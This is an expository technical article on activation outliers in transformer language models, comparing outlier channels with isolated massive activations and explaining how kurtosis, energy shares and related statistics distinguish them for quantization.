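# Outlier channels and isolated outliers in transformer activations, and what kurtosis shows about them

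## Activations, channels and why a few large values cause trouble

Activation outliers are unusually large numbers among the intermediate values that a transformer computes. A transformer, the neural network design behind almost every large language model, processes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It computes thousands of numbers for each token at every layer. Most are small, but a few are tens, hundreds or even thousands of times larger than the rest. These outliers make a trained model hard to compress, and researchers have had to work out whether the model would work as well without them.

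### The activation matrix and the residual stream

At each layer, a transformer represents each token of a text by a vector of d numbers, called the token's activations. For a text of T tokens, these vectors form a T × d activation matrix, with one row per token and one column per channel. A channel is one coordinate of the vector, at the same position for every token; many papers call it a feature, a hidden dimension or an embedding dimension. BERT-base, a text model Google released in 2018, has 768 channels. Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, has 4,096, so a text of 2,048 tokens produces about 8.4 million activations per layer.

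Each layer changes a token's vector h by addition:

new h = h + f(h)

Here f stands for what the layer computes using attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, a large number that one layer puts into a channel stays there until a later layer cancels it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced this in Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. The middle layers typically changed the affected channels by amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the outliers already in them.

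In most current language models the attention and feed-forward steps do not work on the raw stream. They take a rescaled copy of each token's vector, an arrangement that engineers call pre-norm, and the stream itself keeps its original size. Two rescaling formulas are common, and Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, compared them:

LayerNorm: yᵢ = gᵢ (hᵢ − μ) / σ + bᵢ

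RMSNorm: yᵢ = gᵢ hᵢ / √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's d activations, while g and b are constants the model learns for each channel. RMSNorm leaves out the mean and b. Both formulas divide the whole vector by a single number, which one huge activation can dominate. Suppose 4,095 channels hold values of size 1 and the last one holds 2,000. The root mean square is then about 31, so RMSNorm with g = 1 turns the 2,000 into 64 and shrinks every ordinary value to 0.03. An outlier's size can therefore differ greatly between the residual stream and the normalized copy, so measurements from the two places are not directly comparable.

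### Storing activations in eight bits

Quantization compresses a trained model by replacing its 16-bit or 32-bit numbers with small integers. According to *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021), going from 32 bits to 8 cuts memory by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16. Both the weights and the activations have to be integers to get the speedup as well as the memory savings.

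The usual method is uniform quantization, which rounds every number to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. With 8 bits and a grid symmetric around zero, the integers run from −127 to 127, and the simplest rule lets the largest value in the matrix fix the spacing:

s = max|x| / 127, q = round(x / s), recovered x = s · q

The number s is the scale, or step size. Rounding moves a value by at most s/2. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, call the rule absmax quantization and point out that a single outlier makes the grid coarser for every other value in the matrix.

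If the largest value is 60, a realistic size for an outlier in a large model, the step is 60/127, or about 0.47. Activations of 0.5 and 0.3 both round to level 1 and come back as 0.47, and an activation of 0.2 rounds to zero. If ordinary values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the middle three levels hold about 84% of them and the middle five hold about 98%, so the other 250 or so are almost unused. If the largest value is 2 instead, the step drops to about 0.016, the values 0.2 and 0.3 come back as 0.205 and 0.299, and the range from −1 to 1 covers about 127 levels.

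*SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for how many levels a channel can use in 8-bit quantization. If the largest magnitude in channel i is mᵢ and the largest in the whole matrix is m, the channel has about 2⁸ · mᵢ/m levels. For the ordinary channels in the paper, that was two or three.

Rounding errors also accumulate in the residual stream, so Kaliaperumal (2026), in *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization*, writes the error at a given layer as the sum of the errors from all the layers before it. If those errors are independent, their variances add, but if they are consistently biased in one direction, the total grows faster, in proportion to depth.

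There is an obvious way out, which is to stop the largest value from setting the scale. The engineer picks a threshold c, sets s = c/127, and replaces anything beyond ±c by ±c. This is clipping. It buys a finer grid at the price of large errors on the clipped values, and the expected squared error splits into two parts, as in the formula from *Pruning vs Quantization* (2023), given here for a symmetric range:

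error = ∫ (recovered x − x)² p(x) dx over |x| ≤ c, plus ∫ (|x| − c)² p(x) dx over |x| > c

The first integral is rounding error and the second is clipping error. Lowering c reduces rounding error but increases clipping error. In image models, this can improve accuracy substantially. Nagel and colleagues quantized the activations of ResNet18, an image classifier that scores 69.7% at full precision. At 4 bits, it scored 18.8% when the largest value set the range and 31.4% when they chose the range that minimized squared error. At 8 bits, the choice made no difference. So it was reasonable to try clipping on transformers too.

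### Two pictures of the large values

Whether it should work depends on how the large values are arranged. They may be isolated, so that one token has a value of 60 in one channel while the neighbouring values in its row and column are ordinary. Or a few whole columns of the matrix may be large for most tokens and most texts. Kaliaperumal describes this as a contrast between rare scalar outliers and structured channel dominance. We would expect the two arrangements to give different results in three kinds of test.

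Clipping large values reduces the total error when the outlier is a single entry, but not when it is a whole channel. Suppose all ordinary values in the same matrix of 2,048 tokens and 4,096 channels lie between −2 and 2. The mean squared rounding error is roughly s²/12, where s is the rounding step, so it is about 0.019 per entry with a maximum of 60 and almost zero with a maximum of 2. If exactly one entry is 60, clipping it to 2 adds a squared error of 58², or 3,364. Averaged over all 8.4 million entries, that is 0.0004 per entry, far less than the rounding error it removes. If one whole channel is at 60, clipping adds 0.82 per entry, about 44 times the rounding error it removes.

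That calculation weights every entry equally, but some entries may matter more to the network than others. Nagel and colleagues make this point about the last layer of a classifier, where a few large values determine the answer but minimizing squared error mainly preserves the many small ones. Clipping even an isolated value could be harmful if later layers depend on it.

A cleaner test is to compare using one scale for the whole matrix, one per token, and one per channel. For each option, the table shows how many ordinary values in the example still have the coarse step of 0.47.

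| Scales | One isolated entry of 60 | One channel at 60 for every token |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole matrix | 8,388,607 | 8,386,560 |
| One per token | 4,095 | 8,386,560 |
| One per channel | 2,047 | 0 |

Using a separate scale for each token limits the loss of precision from an isolated outlier to one row, and using one for each channel limits it to one column. Per-token scales do not help with an outlier channel, because every row contains a large value, but per-channel scales remove the problem. If a model recovers under per-channel scales but not under per-token scales, that is therefore good evidence of outlier channels.

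Engineers do not always use a separate scale for each activation channel, because doing so makes matrix multiplication less efficient, as *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2021) explains. Each output is a sum over channels of weight times activation. If all channels share one activation scale, the chip can add up the integer products and multiply by the scale once at the end, but separate scales stay inside the sum, so the chip has to rescale repeatedly. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by dividing each activation channel by a fixed factor and multiplying the matching weights by the same factor, which leaves the layer's output unchanged. *Efficient INT8 Inference of Small NLP Models on Server CPUs* (2026) uses their method to handle activation outliers.

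Per-channel scaling handles isolated outliers poorly, though. A single spike inflates the factor for its channel, and dividing the channel's ordinary values by that factor makes them too small for the grid. *Rotated Runtime Smooth* (2024) calls these values "victims". In *OScaR*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in the stored attention keys of language models. A per-channel scale works well only when tokens have similar sizes within the channel. With only 2 bits per number, a few tokens that differ sharply from the rest can make the scale unsuitable. In their text models, these tokens were mostly unusually small.

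The last test is to set the large values to zero, run the model, and measure how much worse it performs. If the outliers are accidents, performance should drop very little. If a few channels are large for nearly every token, serious damage seems more likely, because zeroing them removes coordinates that every later layer can use. But knowing whether outliers are isolated or fill whole channels is less help in predicting the result of this test than of the others, since the model might depend on an isolated value or make little use of a large channel.

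A large value can also matter without carrying any information about the text. In the equation y = Wx + b, the constant b is the same for every input, yet removing it changes every output. A channel that always holds 60 could work the same way. An experiment is therefore more informative if it compares deleting outliers with deleting equally many ordinary values, and also tries replacing the outliers with their average instead of zero.

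### Mixed cases and attention sinks

Both arrangements can occur in the same layer, as *DuQuant* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found in Llama 2 7B. It uses "normal outliers" for channels that are large across all tokens and "massive outliers" for much larger values at very few tokens. *Quantization Meets dLLMs* (2025) applies the same division to diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes. Their massive outliers are spread over more tokens than those in models that write from left to right.

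*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a single number that exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude. It distinguishes this from an outlier channel, which is a whole column. Massive activations are rare across tokens, but they are not randomly placed. They occur in the same few channels, mostly at the first token or at punctuation. An engineer can list the outlier channels before the model runs, but the positions of outlier tokens depend on the input, as *PrefixQuant* (2024) points out.

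Tokens with massive activations are often also attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the attention weight despite carrying little content. In attention, each token distributes weights over itself and the tokens before it, and these weights must add up to one even when nothing earlier in the text is relevant. In trained models, a large share of the weight then goes to a sink, often the first token.

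Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace the overlap between massive activations and attention sinks to normalization. RMSNorm shrinks the ordinary channels of tokens with massive activations, so these tokens all have nearly the same vector whatever the text is. This gives attention a fixed target for its spare weight. They also trained models that had sinks but no massive activations, so sinks don't require massive activations. Still, the overlap is a reason to suspect that at least some of the large values serve a function.

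This raises three questions. Do the large values in trained models occur at scattered entries, along whole channels, or at a few tokens within a few channels? How can we measure this, given that kurtosis, the usual statistic for extreme values, may not distinguish these cases? And could a model perform just as well without the large values?

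## What kurtosis and energy shares measure

Kurtosis expresses how strongly the largest members of a set of numbers outweigh the rest. In its simplest form it is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average second power:

kurtosis = mean(x⁴) / (mean(x²))²

Kurtosis here is the mean fourth power divided by the square of the mean square. The numbers 1, 1, 1 and 1 have a kurtosis of 1. The numbers 0, 0, 0 and 2 have the same mean square, but their mean fourth power is 4, so their kurtosis is 4. Multiplying every number by ten doesn't change the kurtosis, because the numerator and denominator both grow by a factor of 10⁴. A normal distribution centered at zero has a kurtosis of 3 whatever its width, and some authors subtract this 3 and report the excess kurtosis.

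The formula takes one list of numbers, but there are several ways to get one from an activation matrix. Papers on activation outliers use different lists, and some do not specify which. For one of the matrices worked out below, two common choices give kurtosis values of 4 and 250,000.

### Three lists from one matrix

Let xₜⱼ be the activation of token t in channel j. Pooled kurtosis treats all T × d entries as one sample, ignoring their rows and columns. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) compute it in excess form for whole matrices. They also compute it for 16 × 16 blocks, because NVFP4, the 4-bit format they study, gives each small block its own scale.

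Per-token kurtosis takes one row at a time:

Kₜ = meanⱼ(xₜⱼ⁴) / (meanⱼ(xₜⱼ²))²

Here meanⱼ is an average over channels. Authors then usually average Kₜ over tokens. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, treat the first token separately from the others.

Channel-RMS kurtosis reverses the order. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, first reduce every channel to its root mean square over tokens, and only then compare channels:

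sⱼ = √meanₜ(xₜⱼ²)

channel-RMS kurtosis = meanⱼ(sⱼ⁴) / (meanⱼ(sⱼ²))²

The paper uses this form because it connects kurtosis to how similar different tokens' vectors are, and it uses that connection to explain what happens during training.

The max-median ratio, also from He and colleagues, is a token's largest absolute activation divided by its median absolute activation, so it avoids fourth powers. It is 1 when all magnitudes are equal and has no upper limit. He and colleagues usually average it over tokens, but in one comparison they take the maximum instead.

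In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) measures an outlier's size and structure separately, using excess kurtosis for size. For structure, Vemula averages each channel's absolute activation over tokens and divides the largest average by the median average to get the fixed-dimension ratio. Vemula also records how much larger the top channel is at the first token than over all tokens, and the fraction of layers in which the same channel is largest.

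### Energy shares and the effective number of channels

Kurtosis looks unrelated to the energy shares that other papers report, but for a single token they are the same information. Write E for the token's energy, x₁² + … + x_d², and pⱼ = xⱼ²/E for the share of channel j. The mean square is then E/d. Since xⱼ⁴ = E²pⱼ², the mean fourth power is E² · Σpⱼ² / d. Dividing this by (E/d)² cancels E and leaves

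kurtosis = d · Σ pⱼ²

If all channels have equal shares of 1/d, the sum of squared shares is 1/d and the kurtosis is 1. If one channel holds all the energy, the sum is 1 and the kurtosis is d, so a token with 4,096 channels cannot have a kurtosis above 4,096. If m channels share all the energy equally, the kurtosis is d/m. Dividing d by the kurtosis therefore gives an effective number of channels. The same algebra works for channel-RMS kurtosis, with the shares of whole channels in place of pⱼ, and for pooled kurtosis, with the shares of single entries in place of pⱼ and T × d in place of d.

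If a token has one value of 30 and 999 values from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, its energy is about 900 + 999 = 1,899, and the large value holds 47% of it. The fourth powers add up to about 810,000 + 2,997, so the kurtosis is 1,000 × 812,997 / 1,899², or about 225. The effective number of channels is 4.4 rather than 1 because the other 999 values hold the remaining 53% of the energy.

It also means that a kurtosis does not determine the energy share of the largest channel. A token with four channels at 24% each, and almost nothing elsewhere, has a kurtosis of about 225 as well. What kurtosis does give is a range, because Σpⱼ² can be no larger than the biggest share and no smaller than its square:

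K/d ≤ largest share ≤ √(K/d)

With K = 225 and d = 1,000, the largest share must lie between 22.5% and 47.4%.

Top-k energy share is more direct. It adds up the energy shares of the k largest channels, with k often set as a percentage of the width. Kaliaperumal reports that the top 1% of channels hold 55% of the energy at layer 11 of a BERT-base model. The paper's formula has no token index, so it is unclear whether the top 1% is one fixed set of channels or a new set for each token. A high share shows that the same channels dominate throughout only if the set is fixed. The baseline is about 8% for normally distributed activations if we pick the largest 1% separately for each token, but close to 1% if we pick the channels once for the whole matrix and all channels are alike.

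For the same layer, Kaliaperumal gives a kurtosis of 271. By the identity, a vector of 768 channels whose top 1% hold 55% of the energy has the highest kurtosis when a single channel has nearly all of that 55%, and the kurtosis is then about 768 × 0.55², or 230. So 271 is too high for one vector with that energy share. It may be a pooled value, or an average over tokens with very different shares. Subtracting a large common mean from the channels could also raise the kurtosis. Kaliaperumal defines kurtosis only as the "fourth standardized moment", so we can't tell which explanation is right.

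A third way to summarize the shares is entropy. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, define a concentration degree,

R = log d + Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

with natural logarithms. It is 0 when all shares are equal and log d when one channel has everything. They found that massive activations arise when one particular channel in the input to an early feed-forward network takes a large enough value. To explain this, they worked out how strongly a large value in each input channel would drive each of the network's 8,192 internal units. For the gating channel of LLaMA-3.2-1B, those coefficients had a concentration degree of 9.009 out of a possible 9.011. The average over all input channels was 2.908. These are concentrations of coefficients computed from weights, not of activations, but the formula applies to any vector.

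Dividing d by eᴿ gives another effective number of channels. In Mao and colleagues' example, it is 1.002 for the gating channel and about 450 for an input channel with the average score. This number is never smaller than the one from kurtosis and can be much larger. For the token with one value of 30, it is about 51, while kurtosis gives 4.4. The 999 small shares contribute almost nothing once squared, whereas entropy keeps most of their weight. The two numbers are not interchangeable, so a paper that reports "a few effective channels" needs to specify which one it uses.

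### Why 3 is the reference value

A kurtosis of 225 is high, but we also need to know what value to expect from a network with no outliers. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) worked this out for per-token kurtosis in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They wanted to measure unusual channels without setting an arbitrary threshold for what counts as large.

Their argument starts from how layers use the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream through one weight matrix and writes back to it through another. We could rotate the whole stream, so that every old channel becomes a mixture of all the new ones, and undo the rotation inside those matrices. The model would still compute exactly the same function. Nothing in this design makes one channel more meaningful than another, and in that sense the stream has no privileged basis (no preferred axes).

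If the model has no preferred axes, each feature it represents should point in a random direction. A standard way to generate a random direction in d dimensions is to draw d independent numbers from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and rescale the resulting vector to length 1. A token's activation vector is a weighted sum of such directions. Since sums and multiples of Gaussian numbers are also Gaussian, the token's d activations should look like d draws from one Gaussian, and their kurtosis should be 3. A single large feature does not change this, because it contributes only about 1/√d of its size to each channel. In the tested model, which has 1,280 channels, a feature of size 60 would add less than 2 to a typical channel.

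The model's residual stream was far above 3. Elhage and colleagues then applied one fixed random rotation to the same activations and measured again, and this time the result was almost exactly 3. The rotation does not remove any energy or any information. It only changes the axes, so the high values must have come from an alignment between large features and individual channels. (Their later training runs look for what causes the alignment.)

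Elhage and colleagues point out that a mean kurtosis above 3 shows that the axes are special, but that the axes can also be special when it is 3. Suppose each channel held a different feature, and each feature's strength followed a bell curve with the same spread. Every channel would have a distinct meaning, which a rotation would destroy, but the kurtosis would still be 3. They thought this unlikely in practice because many features seem to be sparse, meaning that they are absent from most tokens. Special axes can also produce a kurtosis below 3. If every activation were either 1 or −1, for example, the kurtosis would be 1.

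Small departures from 3 mean little, because the kurtosis of 1,000 Gaussian numbers varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Averaging over many tokens reduces this noise if their vectors are unrelated. Averaging helps less when all the tokens share one strong direction, because each token's vector then contains the same random pattern.

The reference value for channel-RMS kurtosis is 1, not 3, because averaging squares over many tokens gives similar channels nearly equal values of sⱼ.

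### Three matrices with the same kind of outlier

Three example matrices show how the statistics respond to different arrangements of outliers. Each has 1,000 tokens and 1,000 channels, and all entries except the outliers are drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. In matrix A, one channel is 30 at every token. Matrix B also has 1,000 values of 30, but they are scattered so that each token and each channel has exactly one. In matrix C, the only outlier is a single entry of 1,000.

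| Statistic | A: one channel at 30 | B: scattered 30s | C: one entry of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token kurtosis, mean | 225 | 225 | 4 |
| Channel-RMS kurtosis | 225 | 1 | 251 |
| Pooled kurtosis | 225 | 225 | 250,000 |
| Max-median ratio, mean | 44 | 44 | 7 |
| Fixed-dimension ratio | 38 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Energy in the top 1% of channels | 48% | 1% | 51% |

Every row of A and B has the same values as the token from the earlier calculation, so per-token kurtosis is 225 in both. Pooled kurtosis is also 225, since the two matrices contain the same numbers in different places. Channel-RMS kurtosis differs between them. In A, one channel has a mean square of 900 and the others have about 1. In B, every channel has the same mean square, about 1.9, so the channel-RMS kurtosis is 1.

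In C, the token with the large entry has a kurtosis of 998. The other 999 tokens have a kurtosis of about 3, so the mean across tokens is 4 and the median is 3. The affected channel has a mean square of about 1,001, so channel-RMS kurtosis is 1,000 × (1,001² + 999) / (1,001 + 999)², or 251. This is close to A's 225, even though A has a thousand large values and C has only one. Across all entries, the mean square is 2 and the mean fourth power is just over a million, so pooled kurtosis is 250,000.

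We can explain the pooled figures by writing them as a product:

pooled kurtosis = channel-RMS kurtosis × average kurtosis within channels

The average has to weight each channel by sⱼ⁴, so the largest channels account for nearly all of it. In A, the large channel is constant, with an internal kurtosis of 1, so the product is 225 × 1. In B, the channels are equal but each contains one spike, so the product is 1 × 225. In C, both factors are large, roughly 250 × 1,000. A pooled value of 225 may therefore come from differences between channels or within them.

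None of the three kurtosis figures alone distinguishes all three matrices, but per-token and channel-RMS kurtosis together do. Both are high in A, only the per-token value is high in B, and only the channel-RMS value is high in C.

The fixed-dimension ratio comes closest to distinguishing outlier channels from isolated outliers on its own, because it averages absolute values, which a single huge entry affects less than it affects a mean square. The ratio still depends on the size of the spike, and an entry of about 29,000 in C would give the same ratio as A. C has an entry of 1,000 but a ratio of only 2.3, although Vemula calls a high ratio the defining sign of a massive activation. The ratio is better evidence of an outlier channel that stays large over many tokens.

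Computing kurtosis for each block can also help distinguish A from B. A 16 × 16 block that includes part of A's large channel contains sixteen values of 30 and has an uncentred kurtosis of about 15, while a block of B with one value of 30 has about 156. Dong and colleagues found high kurtosis in individual blocks even where the whole matrix had a moderate value, so a moderate value for the matrix does not rule out problems in the small groups that share a scale.

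Real layers can contain both arrangements at once, and then even the two statistics together can fail to reveal the single entry. If A's large channel and C's single entry are in different channels of the same matrix, per-token kurtosis is about 226 and channel-RMS kurtosis about 216, much like the values for A alone. The single entry does raise pooled kurtosis, to about 119,000. Reporting the affected token separately would also reveal it, because that token has a kurtosis of 996 and the others have 225. If massive activations occur mostly at the first token, reporting that token on its own, as Kaul and colleagues do, is an easy way to find them.

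### Constant channels and the question of centring

A channel can have a lot of energy without varying at all. Its mean square over tokens splits exactly into two parts,

sⱼ² = μⱼ² + σⱼ²

where μⱼ is the channel's mean over tokens and σⱼ² is its variance. In A, the large channel has a mean of 30 and a variance of zero. It holds 47% of the energy, and it is also the least variable channel in the matrix.

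This difficulty affects Kaliaperumal's paper, whose equations for structured channel dominance require a few channels to have far more variance than the rest, while its evidence is a share of energy. A has no dominant channel under the variance definition, although it has an extreme one when measured by energy. Energy is more relevant to quantization with a single scale, because a channel fixed at 30 stretches the grid as much as one that varies and reaches 30. For studying what information the model represents about a text, variance is more relevant, since a value that is the same for every token can't distinguish between tokens.

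In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the energy in real outlier channels is constant in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. They subtracted each channel's mean and then examined the largest 0.1% of entries. For each entry, they divided the squared mean of its channel by the entry's own square. Early in training, the means contributed almost nothing. Late in training, the median ratio in deep layers was about 95%. The square root of that ratio is about 97%, which is the share of a typical outlier's size that comes from its channel's mean in those layers.

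After the subtraction, the activations were much closer to a bell curve than before. Cao and colleagues therefore model an outlier channel as a bell curve centred away from zero, and show how much this shift increases the frequency of large activations. If a channel has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0, its activation exceeds 6 in absolute value on about two in a billion tokens. If the mean is 5, it does so on 16% of tokens. Pooling such a channel with a thousand ordinary ones produces a histogram with a long tail, even though no single channel has one.

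*Understanding LLM Quantization through Activation-Guided Compensation and Orthogonal Residuals* (2026) bases its method on the same idea. It represents each persistent outlier channel as a level shared by all tokens plus a deviation for each token, and keeps only the deviations with the ordinary activations.

Textbook kurtosis subtracts a mean before taking powers, and the choice of mean matters here. Kaul and colleagues subtract each token's mean over its channels. This barely affects a token with one outlier, since a value of 30 among 1,000 channels moves the mean by only 0.03. He and colleagues do not centre at all, and they found no qualitative difference when they tried centring across channels. That check does not cover subtracting each channel's mean over tokens, which would reduce channel-RMS kurtosis in A from 225 to about 1.

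Centring across channels matters when the channels have a large common value. Kaul and colleagues analyse an idealized rotation that spreads one outlier evenly across all channels. With 1,000 channels and an outlier of 1,000, each channel ends up at about 32 plus Gaussian noise. The centred kurtosis is 3, as they state, but the uncentred kurtosis is about 1.004 because the channels are nearly equal.

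### Width, sample size and power-law tails

Kurtosis can be as high as the model's width d, so wider models can have higher values without being more dominated by outliers. Kaul and colleagues calculate the kurtosis of a token with one outlier of size a and Gaussian noise elsewhere. If a equals d, the kurtosis is close to d − 4, so it grows with the width. They consider a = d a cautious assumption because the largest activations in their models were well above d.

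Their measurements fit the argument. The table gives the average kurtosis over layers for four GPT2-style models they trained in the ordinary way. It also gives the width divided by that kurtosis, which is a rough effective number of channels.

| Channels | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Effective channels, first token | Effective channels, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 314 | 78 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
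| 768 | 515 | 142 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| 1,024 | 820 | 162 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| 2,048 | 1,657 | 352 | 1.2 | 5.8 |

Kurtosis increases about fivefold at the first token and four- to fivefold at the other tokens. The effective number of channels falls only from 1.6 to 1.2 at the first token and hardly changes at the others, so most of the apparent growth in outliers comes from the increase in width.

If the outlier keeps a fixed size, kurtosis rises and then falls as width grows. One value of 30 gives a kurtosis of about 81 among 100 channels, 225 among 1,000, 135 among 4,096 and 47 among 16,384. Kurtosis peaks when the width equals the square of the outlier, where the outlier and the noise have equal energy. Comparing kurtosis between models of different widths is therefore risky, and comparing K/d or the energy shares is safer.

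The number of tokens also matters, at least for channel-RMS kurtosis. A's value stays at 225 however many tokens we include. C's value falls as more ordinary tokens dilute the spike, from 827 with 100 tokens to 251 with 1,000 and 9 with 10,000. If a model produces one massive activation per text, text length will affect the result. When channel-RMS kurtosis falls steadily as texts get longer, a few tokens are probably responsible for the high values.

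Normalization can change the figures even more. RMSNorm with all gains equal to 1 rescales every token to the same energy. If we measure C after this step, per-token kurtosis is still 4, because rescaling a token does not affect its kurtosis. Pooled kurtosis falls from 250,000 to 4, because it equals the average per-token kurtosis when all tokens have the same energy. Channel-RMS kurtosis falls from 251 to about 1. For A, all three stay near 225.

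*Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) uses the standard deviation of channel magnitudes, which depends on absolute size and so doubles if all activations double. Like channel-RMS kurtosis, it keeps only one number per channel. It was comparatively low for one layer even though that layer had large values in several tokens and a high quantization error.

Some distributions have no finite kurtosis to estimate. Kaliaperumal assumes that activations have a power-law tail, in which the probability of exceeding a size t falls off as t^(−α) with α below 4. The mean fourth power is the integral of 4t³ times that probability. For large t the integrand behaves like t^(3−α), so the integral is infinite when α is 4 or less. If α is between 2 and 4, the mean square is finite and the population kurtosis is infinite. If α is 2 or less, the mean square is also infinite and the kurtosis ratio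 is undefined.

The kurtosis of a sample from such a distribution is still finite, but it depends on the sample size. For n independent entries, its typical value grows roughly as n^(4/α − 1). With α = 3, a thousand times more data makes the kurtosis about ten times larger. Kaliaperumal computed the statistics from 64 validation examples and did not estimate α, so it is unclear how much the reported 271 would change with more text. BERT applies LayerNorm after each addition to the stream, which caps every activation at roughly the LayerNorm gain times √d plus a constant, so the kurtosis could not grow indefinitely. Below that cap, the largest few entries could still determine the result.

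A kurtosis of 271 is not evidence for a power law, because pooled kurtosis can be the same for A and B. Independent draws from a power law would scatter their large values as in B, while a few nearly constant channels would give A. To tell them apart, we have to check whether the same channels are large from one token to the next.

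## Where large values sit in trained models

Researchers have made this check on dozens of trained models by running text through each one and recording the channel and token of every value above a chosen threshold. They have found outlier channels and massive activations, often in the same model. In the residual stream, even the massive activations occur in only a few fixed channels. Outliers look widely scattered only inside the feed-forward networks. The papers use different thresholds and measure at different places in the network, which explains some of their apparent contradictions.

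### Outlier channels in models up to 13 billion parameters

Dettmers and colleagues counted outliers in ten language models with 117 million to 13 billion parameters. Four were versions of GPT-2, five came from Meta's Fairseq software, and one was EleutherAI's GPT-J. They examined the vectors that enter the attention projections and the first matrix of each feed-forward network, most of which are normalized copies of the residual stream. They classed a channel as an outlier channel if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions.

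In the model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outliers, all in 6 of the 4,096 channels, for an average of 25,000 per outlier channel. If they were spread evenly over all channels, each would have about 37.

The threshold of 6 came from quantization tests, in which keeping 16-bit precision for every channel with a value that large was enough to stop the loss of accuracy. Dettmers and colleagues set the other two thresholds to detect a single outlier channel in their smallest model. An isolated value of 60 fails both, so the count of 150,000 excludes isolated outliers. There is some indirect evidence that such outliers were few. The quantization method sets aside any channel with even one value above 6, and the paper reports no more than seven such channels for models up to 13 billion parameters.

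The table shows the five Fairseq models. The last column is the median value of each model's most common outlier.

| Parameters | Outlier channels | Layers affected | Token positions affected | Median value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2 | 25% | 22% | −23 |
| 1.3 billion | 4 | 64% | 47% | −21 |
| 2.7 billion | 5 | 52% | 18% | −16 |
| 6.7 billion | 6 | 100% | 75% | −40 |
| 13 billion | 7 | 100% | 73% | −58 |

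In the Fairseq models that Dettmers and colleagues tested, outliers spread to every layer somewhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. They tested no Fairseq model between those sizes, so we can't tell how sudden the change is. They describe a sudden shift between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, but their 6-billion model is GPT-J, which a different group trained with different software, so size is not the only difference. The spread looks gradual when compared with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

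Most of the outlier channels also keep the same sign, including all six in the 6.7-billion-parameter model. This fits Cao and colleagues' later finding that a typical outlier late in training consists mostly of its channel's mean.

### Massive activations in Llama 2

Sun, Chen and colleagues searched the residual stream for large individual values instead of whole channels. A short sentence of roughly ten tokens, with 4,096 channels each, produces about 40,000 activations at a middle layer of Llama 2 7B. At most four of these were massive. In one example, the four had magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The next largest value was 157, the tenth largest was 46, and the median was 0.2.

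Across 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each, the massive activations in Llama 2 7B were always in channels 1415 and 2533. They appeared at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. A text with neither mark had only two massive activations. Llama 2 13B had them in channels 2100 and 4743, at the first token only. In Mixtral 8x7B, they were in channels 2070 and 3398, and the tokens also included words such as "and" and "of".

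In the example, the first magnitude is 1.69 times the second, and the third is 1.68 times the fourth. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found this regularity in several models, where the affected channels become large together and the ratios between them barely change. The four numbers are therefore probably two copies of one pattern, with the copy at the second token about 30% as large as the copy at the first.

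The values also vary little from text to text. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the largest in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 over the 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141. In Llama 2 13B, the largest averaged −1,278, with a standard deviation of 15, about 1% of the average's magnitude. By comparison, an activation of median size in the 7B model averaged 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3.

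### Both kinds of outlier in one model

Sun, Chen and colleagues then applied the criteria of Dettmers and colleagues to the same models, counting a channel as an outlier only if it met the criteria on more than 90 of the 100 texts. Llama 2 7B had 10 outlier channels and Llama 2 13B had 25. None of these channels had massive activations.

Part of this result follows from the definitions. Two tokens out of 4,096 are 0.05% of a text, far below the 6% required for an outlier channel. But the definitions don't explain why channel 1415 wasn't also moderately large at many other tokens. The count of 10 is harder to compare with the 6 channels in the older model, because Sun, Chen and colleagues generally measured the residual stream, while Dettmers and colleagues mostly measured normalized inputs.

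When a matrix contains both outlier channels and isolated outliers, which kind stands out depends on the statistic. For example, in a text of 4,096 tokens, channel 1415 might be 2,622 at the first token, 802 at the first full stop, and ordinary elsewhere. Its mean square would be about 1,800, compared with 36 for a channel that stays at 6 for every token. The mean absolute values would be about 1 for channel 1415 and 6 for the steady channel, which reverses the order. Channel-RMS kurtosis uses squares, so on this text it would mostly reflect two tokens.

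Per-token kurtosis would show the two tokens clearly. If the values 2,622 and 1,547 both belong to the first token, they hold about 74% and 26% of its energy. The token's kurtosis is then about 2,500 out of a possible 4,096, which corresponds to 1.6 effective channels. Kaul and colleagues' GPT2-style models had 1.2 to 1.6 effective channels at the first token.

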